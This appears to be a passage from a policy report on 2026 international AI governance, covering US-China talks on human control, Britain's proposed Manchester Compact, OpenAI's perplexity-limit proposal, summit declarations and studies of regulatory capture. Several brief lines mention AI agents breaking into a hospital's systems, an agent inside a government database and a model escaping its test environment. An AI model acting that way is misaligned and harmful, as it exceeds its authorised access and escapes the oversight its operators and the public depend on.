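That week, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that AI must stay "always under human control".

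US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already met privately with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Under the resulting agreement, which the White House published late on 25 September, the two countries would hold regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios).

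The two governments' published versions use different names for their dialogue. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI, which AI researchers normally reserve for systems far beyond human ability. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new name. But ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's text, which refers throughout to "AI", as does the news agency Xinhua's own report, *Urgent* (2026).

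Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose. If AI agents run by a Chinese company accidentally broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing might treat this as a police matter, while Washington might expect a call within the hour. That same week, Bengio had asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents, but neither announcement contains one.

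Company heads had social access to the summit too. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported beforehand that Altman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple were expected at the state dinner for Xi. The same group had been in Beijing in May, when the presidents discussed AI guardrails and signed nothing. A dinner invitation is weak evidence of influence, but one of Xi's main requests was for looser American controls on advanced chips, which Nvidia makes.

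### Shenzhen: what the leaders put in writing

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China repeated in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

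Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, in a CNBC interview. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he ranked this among the main achievements of the trip. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

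| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks, September | "SI Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November | What the talks should produce |
| Incident channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Which incidents count, and what to report |
| General safeguards, November | Some "joint guardrails" needed | AI "always under human control" | What the guardrails are |
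| Military decisions, November | Humans always involved, according to Bessent | Not in the written statements | Whether China shares Bessent's version |

The word "involved" is also vague. For an air defence system, it could mean that an officer approves every shot, or just that an officer switches the system on in the morning. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

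An oral understanding may still be useful, since officials on both sides can refer to it when they draft a firmer agreement. But other governments cannot join it, nobody can check compliance with it, and a later president can deny that it existed.

Industrial rivalry continued alongside the talks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The leaders also discussed roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions and Chinese purchases of farm products. AI safety was one item in a much larger trade negotiation, and either side could exchange it for other concessions.

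### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham had presented the country as an honest broker for a global AI deal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

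- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal returns to the theme Britain chose for Bletchley, and Burnham prepared it in a similar way. Two days before his announcement he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Altman. He based his warning on these conversations and on advice from Britain's AI Security Institute. At his request, the institute published a letter saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits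 Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). So the government had its own source besides the companies, which Rishi Sunak lacked when he announced the first summit.

Burnham insisted that "elected governments" must shape AI's future, but so far he has mostly sought voluntary cooperation, as Britain did in 2023. He called on companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

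The third guardrail resembles South Africa's proposal for independent evaluation, which could make Ramaphosa's government an ally. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, so the government using the benefits chatbot could ask British specialists whether the underlying model was safe to use. But someone wrongly refused housing support would gain no new way to appeal, because none of the guardrails deals with individual remedies.

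The United States is the harder obstacle. The G20 works by consensus, and Kratsios had just told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States accepted the Delhi declaration because it created no authority and little obligation. Britain may have to choose between a compact with real independent checks and one the United States will sign. The AI Security Institute promised to publish details of new standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, so other governments will soon have a more precise text to accept or refuse.

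### Who supplies the yardstick?

On the day Burnham spoke, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. Under it, leading developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

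A limit needs a unit of measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. A score of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A limit would be a score that no model may go below without extra safeguards.

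The measure is attractive because it is a single number that researchers can calculate for any model whose probabilities they can see. Scores have also tended to improve as models have become more capable.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A company at the limit could move its computing power to this kind of training, which can make an agent much better at finding security holes without making it better at predicting text.

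At Bletchley, companies gained access because they had the models, and in Paris investors gained it with money. Here, a company that supplies the measure sets the agenda by technical means, because it influences what governments will later regard as the problem. If officials are deciding how low a model's perplexity may fall, they will discuss general capability and not biased decisions, lost jobs or concentrated ownership, because none of these affects the score.

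The choice of measure also determines who has to stop first. Each company knows roughly where its next model will fall, and has a reason to prefer a scale on which a rival reaches the limit sooner. If the test uses public text, developers may already have trained on it, which makes a score look better than it should. OpenAI's published record of progress, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), avoids that problem by using the company's own code as the test text, but outsiders cannot inspect that code. A regulator would have to build its own secret test and would need access to the models to run it.

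Altman had asked the Security Council in September for common standards for measuring capabilities, and two months later his company proposed one. That is not sinister, since somebody has to go first and few governments could have written the proposal. Kaplan's quick reply also shows that competition between developers can expose weaknesses that officials might have missed in a measure. But both sides of this argument work for companies the limit would bind. The British institute's standards could give governments a public alternative, if the institute does not simply adopt whatever the developers have agreed on by then.

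### Governments and groups outside the rooms

A 2024 UN report found that seven developed countries took part in all of the major AI governance initiatives and 118 countries took part in none, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. The UN Dialogue was supposed to correct this, but the talks of autumn 2026 moved the urgent questions back to smaller groups. Two governments met in Shenzhen, and the G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa belong to the G20, but most developing countries can only hope that the African Union or a neighbour will speak for them.

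Small groups have an advantage when time is short. The United States and China host nearly all the leading developers, and if they could agree on when to stop a dangerous model, countries outside the talks would be safer too. But the damage may occur in a third country, and a bilateral channel between Washington and Beijing gives that country no right to a warning. Australia, for example, had to deal with an agent inside a government database.

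Rights groups had even less of a role, and the theme itself works against them because AI can be under human control and still be used to violate human rights. A police force that uses AI to identify protesters, for example, may have an officer approve every match. China and the United States can therefore both endorse human control without accepting any limit on what people do with AI. The Freedom Online Coalition wants governments to stop using AI for censorship and unlawful surveillance, and a promise to keep an official in charge may not help if officials are the ones directing these uses.

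### The calendar for 2027

In 2027, Britain holds the G20 presidency, China chairs BRICS, and the UN Dialogue meets again in May. The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June.

The Swiss government chose the motto for the 2027 Geneva AI summit, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", in August 2026, before the autumn's talks. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports two priorities: AI as a source of innovation, wellbeing and social progress, and the conditions for reliable and responsible AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, leads the work as the government's delegate and will help define the summit's themes and recruit senior participants. Her experience managing a laboratory owned by many states may make her well placed to discuss shared research or testing.

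In a speech in Bern on 15 September, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said Switzerland's most important goal as host was to show that it offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. He expects Swiss companies and researchers to fill the "innovation" half of the programme, while governments deal mainly with "trust", according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Sunak made a similar argument in 2023, presenting safety as a way to attract business, but Rösti puts investment first.

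The government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the summit, which Netzwoche calls a rather small budget. At the list price of the 2025 AI for Good summit, also in Geneva, 24 Diamond sponsorships would cover that amount. The organisers plan to accept sponsorship, but the government has ruled that sponsors may not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. This rule is clearer than the terms in the ITU's price list, under which a sponsor could have its favoured topics put on a workshop agenda. The rule's value will depend on how the organisers treat speaking slots, private meetings and side events, where a sponsor can gain a great deal without influencing the official agenda.

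The usage figures that companies promised in Delhi are also due before the summit opens.

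## The cases compared: wording, company access and follow-through

The Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit will inherit promises from forums that chose very different themes. The table compares those forums, and its second column gives an institution's mandate where the mandate settled the theme.

| Forum | Stated theme | Main route of company access | Framing that leads the text | Binding? | What followed |
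|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Closed session on testing models | Safety | No | Safety institutes, a scientific report |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Signing public commitments | Safety | No | Ten of 16 original company signatories published a safety framework |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Observer seats, lobbying in Washington | Rights | Yes, once in force | One ratification |
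| Paris, 2025 | Action, in five areas | Investment pledges | Development and innovation | No | Current AI, some data centre projects |
| BRICS, Rio, 2025 | AI governance for the Global South | Business Council advice | Development | No | No joint budget or AI body |
| AI for Good, Geneva, 2025–26 | AI for development goals | Sponsorship and speaking slots | No negotiated text | – | Commission co-chaired by Salesforce's chief |
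| New Delhi AI summit, 2026 | People, Planet and Progress | Exhibition, investment, executives' roundtable | Development and innovation | No | Company usage reports due in 2027 |
| UN Dialogue, 2026 | Development goals and digital divides | Submissions and short speeches | Development and rights (co-chairs' summary) | No | Second session in May 2027 |
| Shanghai conference, 2026 | Cooperation and access | Trade fair backed by the host | Development and innovation (chair's statement) | No | New organisation with nearly 30 members |
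| BRICS, New Delhi, 2026 | Resilience, innovation, cooperation, sustainability | Little public evidence | Development | No | Parliaments repeated the call for access |
| Autumn talks, 2026 | Human control | Security Council briefing, calls with leaders | Safety (separate announcements) | No | Incident channel announced, British compact planned |

So far, legal force has not predicted results. The only treaty in the table is not yet in force, while most of the companies that signed at Seoul did what they said they would. Each had promised to publish a specific document by a specific date, and METR kept a public list of those that had done so. The Rio statement contains no dates, so nobody can say whether a BRICS member is late in carrying it out. The treaty may still matter more in the long run, because a government cannot rewrite it alone the way a company can rewrite its own framework.

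METR's list covers only one set of promises. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) point out that the summit series has no system for tracking commitments from one meeting to the next.

### Five terms and their verbs

A simple rule makes it easier to compare the declarations. It covers five terms: "human rights", "safety", "innovation", "sovereignty" and "access". For each term, find the sentences that contain it and have "we", the signatories, as their subject. Then record the strongest verb attached to it:

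- A verb commits if the signatories promise to act themselves ("resolve", "will").
- It encourages if they favour or urge something ("support", "welcome", "affirm", "call for").
- It merely notes if they acknowledge something ("recognise", "take note").

Only the exact term counts, so "safe" is not "safety" and "accessibility" is not "access".

The next table applies the rule to five political declarations on AI. It uses the versions published by the UK government for Bletchley, the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) for Seoul, the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) for Paris, BRICS for Rio and India's Ministry of External Affairs for New Delhi. It leaves out the Council of Europe's convention, because its verbs create legal duties, and the 2026 BRICS declaration, because it covers many subjects besides AI.

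| Text | "Human rights" | "Safety" | "Innovation" | "Sovereignty" | "Access" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Encourages | Commits | Encourages | Absent | Absent |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | Encourages | Encourages | Encourages | Absent | Absent |
| Paris, 2025 | Encourages | Encourages | Encourages | Absent | Absent |
| BRICS, Rio, 2025 | Absent | Encourages | Commits | Encourages | Encourages |
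| New Delhi, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Notes | Commits | Notes |

The New Delhi text is weaker than Bletchley's, even on the theme India cared about most. In New Delhi, the governments "recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", which requires nothing of them beyond endorsing the text. At Bletchley, they "resolve to support" an international network of research on frontier AI safety, the host's main theme. This is a commitment, and an outsider can check later whether the governments supported such research.

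The summits' support for safety weakened in stages. In Seoul, the leaders said they "strive to promote" cooperation on safety research. The table counts this as encouragement because they promised an effort, not a result. In Paris, the governments commended the first two summits but said only that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". *Leaked*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, found that the Paris text built on none of the earlier summits' commitments.

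In the New Delhi declaration, governments promised only to "foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty", which makes sovereignty a limit on their cooperation rather than its goal. The table also misleads here, because its mechanical rule makes this wording look like a commitment to sovereignty. Hickok and colleagues write that many people welcomed the declaration for its focus on sovereignty, yet the word appears in it just once.

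### Why a word is not a priority

A government can also endorse a term and then avoid the subject. The Bletchley text mentions human rights three times, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reports that France's finance minister said the summit was not the right forum to discuss the signatories' human rights records. Conversely, the Bletchley governments welcomed help for developing countries without using the word "access". In Paris, governments made "AI accessibility" a priority, a phrase the strict rule does not count.

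Published word counts have the same limits. Singh and colleagues found that references to safety fell, which agrees with the table. Their count shows that the language changed, but not who changed it or whether policy changed too.

In the study of fourteen texts by AI executives, Pérez-Urbina tried to go beyond counting words. The method codes each sentence for signs of excessive trust in technology, or of resistance to such trust, and calculates two figures. Adherence is the score for such trust minus the score against it. Balance is the smaller score as a percentage of the larger. A text that scored 40 for and 10 against would have an adherence of 30 and a balance of 25 percent. This separates one-sided advocacy from real debate within a text, which a count of the word "risk" cannot do. The executives' texts became more polarised after the launch of ChatGPT. Pérez-Urbina uses the figures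 only to choose passages for close reading, and nobody appears to have applied the method to the summit declarations.

### Does company access explain the agenda?

In *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam argues that companies have turned the series into something like a trade fair. The article contrasts about 150 academics in New Delhi with "many hundreds" of people from industry. It gives no source for these numbers, and a headcount cannot show who chose the theme.

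*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) offers a more careful test for regulatory capture. A policy must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry's influence on policymakers. By this test, heavy lobbying that changes nothing is not capture, and neither is a bad policy that officials devised alone.

In January and February 2024 they interviewed experts on AI policy, mostly in the United States and none then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. These came up most often in the 17 interviews:

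| Channel of influence | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing what information officials see | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

One expert said, "The battle is being fought on the front of agenda-setting." Interviewees described companies warning of a race with China, or moving the debate to technical details on which officials could not match them. Some said companies choose the measures others use to judge harm. OpenAI did something similar in 2026 when it proposed perplexity as a measure.

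Even so, most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger that both Amba Kak and JD Vance had raised. One of them thought developers were not yet doing this because they had not managed to commercialise their products, a reason that no longer holds. The sample is small, the list may have prompted some answers, and the study concerns national policy rather than summits. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about which policies go against the public interest.

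In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Abeba Birhane, the speaker in the Geneva keynote dispute, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 news articles. They used a list of 27 "capture mechanisms", from lobbying and revolving doors to hyping technology and breaking existing laws. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits.

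They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in the 100 Reuters articles, and at least one in all but 11. Articles averaged about two instances around the first two summits and about three around the Paris summit. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15. Governments often repeated industry's arguments, especially about competitiveness.

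These numbers describe news coverage rather than the amount of capture, and the study makes no causal claim. To build the Reuters sample, the researchers kept headlines containing words such as "OpenAI", "Musk" or "antitrust", which favours stories about company conduct. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles they had collected themselves but in only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, so the results depend heavily on which articles are chosen. The coding also required judgement. Two people read each article, and before discussing it they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, many of the 249 instances would be attempts at influence, not capture.

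Other recent writers disagree about where the danger lies. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), lawmakers who regulate in haste may themselves invite capture. It cites 2025 work by Thomas Metcalf that gives three reasons why AI is prone to capture: technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Yew and Judge that examined how "AI safety" can serve as an argument against oversight. Bletchley is an obvious place to look for that argument, because Sunak offered testing as an alternative to early legislation.

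Comparing the forums also suggests that company access did not determine their themes. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were prominent at both Bletchley and New Delhi, but the Bletchley text committed governments to safety research, while the New Delhi text did not contain the word "safety". At the UN Dialogue, where companies had no special access to leaders, most government speakers still chose development as their theme.

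Company access fits better with an outcome that hardly changed, since none of these forums placed a new legal duty directly on an AI developer. This does not prove that companies captured the forums either, because the BRICS leaders imposed no such duty in Rio, where AI developers had no visible role. The clearest evidence of company influence is in the details. Developers wrote the first safety frameworks, which later rules drew on, and in New Delhi they kept the freedom to choose their own language tests.

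### Five rival explanations

The hosts' industrial ambitions best explain the agendas in Paris, New Delhi and Shanghai. Abhishek Singh, who runs the Indian government's AI programme, said one aim of the New Delhi summit was "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world", according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. Aletihad (2026) reported that India expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years, although the largest pledges made at the summit cover much longer periods. A government with such plans has its own reasons to promote investment, even without companies urging it to.

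France had considered a broader agenda too. Before the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot, who headed it, called for a €500 million fund for public interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing power in developing countries, and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The Current AI initiative resembles the fund, but the Paris statement includes neither of the other two proposals. Their omission meets the test for agenda control because the summit's own head had asked for them, though it remains unclear who dropped them.

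Rivalry between the United States and China explains the competing offers to poorer countries, such as American export packages and free Chinese models. It also helps explain why the autumn talks produced two different accounts. It explains less about the declarations, since both governments accepted the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, which were easy to sign because they required little of either country.

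Changes of government matter most for the United States. It signed the Bletchley text and the Council of Europe's convention under Biden, then refused to sign the Paris statement under Trump and later accepted a New Delhi text that left out rights, safety and the UN. The leading American companies were largely the same throughout. A new leader does not always bring a new theme, though, since Britain proposed a safety agenda under both Sunak in 2023 and Burnham in 2026.

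Poorer countries' demand for access best explains the Rio statement and the speeches at the UN Dialogue. In the wording table, "access" appears only in the two texts adopted in the Global South. Before the Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first while most other groups ranked safety first, so this demand did not come from company lobbying. The governments' preference may not match their citizens', and civil society groups from the same countries asked for both access and remedies.

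AI incidents are the best explanation for the return of safety to the agenda in autumn 2026. Warnings alone had not changed the agenda of the New Delhi summit. Transformer reports that about two weeks before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI said they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. Abhishek Singh acknowledged the risks but said that "the worst has not come true". After the breach at Hugging Face in July, France, which had moved the summits away from safety in 2025, called the Security Council meeting on safety. Incidents do not change every forum's priorities, however. Two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the BRICS leaders adopted a declaration that did not restrain frontier development.

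The Council of Europe's convention became a rights treaty because of the institution's mandate, and the United States and its allies then weakened the rules for companies. Host ambition and AI incidents played little role.

### Splitting the summits in two

Velasco and colleagues would separate summit talks on dangerous models from those on access for poorer countries, with a small core track for advanced AI and a broader one for the public interest. They argue that no other forum is dedicated to the most capable systems, and that a wide agenda could draw the summits into other debates, such as how to govern social media.

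The tracks would also differ in who controls them:

| | Core track | Broader track |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of advanced AI | AI in the public interest |
| Members | Countries strong in AI or its regulation, with leading AI companies perhaps as observers | Countries chosen by the host or proposed by core members |
| Who sets the agenda | The core countries | The host |
| Who may host the summit | Core members | Nobody from this track alone |

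The case for a small group rests on incentives. Lucia Velasco asked in Transformer why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that has almost no AI development. She said it would make no sense to tell every government that a new model at a particular facility had shown signs of "rogue behavior". The smaller meetings at Bletchley and Seoul produced more specific safety promises than those in Paris or New Delhi, which gives her argument some support.

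The main objection to the split is that it returns the decisive questions to the powerful. Core members would control their own agenda, choose the hosts and help select the guests for the broader track. Many of their decisions would also affect access. For example, they might agree that nobody should release open models above a certain capability. If the government with the benefits chatbot had switched to an open model to avoid depending on a foreign supplier, it could lose the next version. It could discuss the consequences in the broader track but could not reopen the decision.

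Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks" instead, in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. They describe a "participation paradox" in which summit hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but rarely let it help set the agenda or make decisions. In New Delhi, the organisers did not admit civil society on the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and company executives attended. A separate public interest track could make this pattern permanent.

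Velasco's argument is convincing for confidential details, such as how a model escaped its test environment. It is much weaker for general rules on testing, open models or the sharing of computing power, which governments can debate without revealing secrets. The core group could therefore keep technical briefings small and give the other countries a vote on rules that restrict their access. The proposal does not include such a vote, and only core members would sit on the committee that runs the summits.
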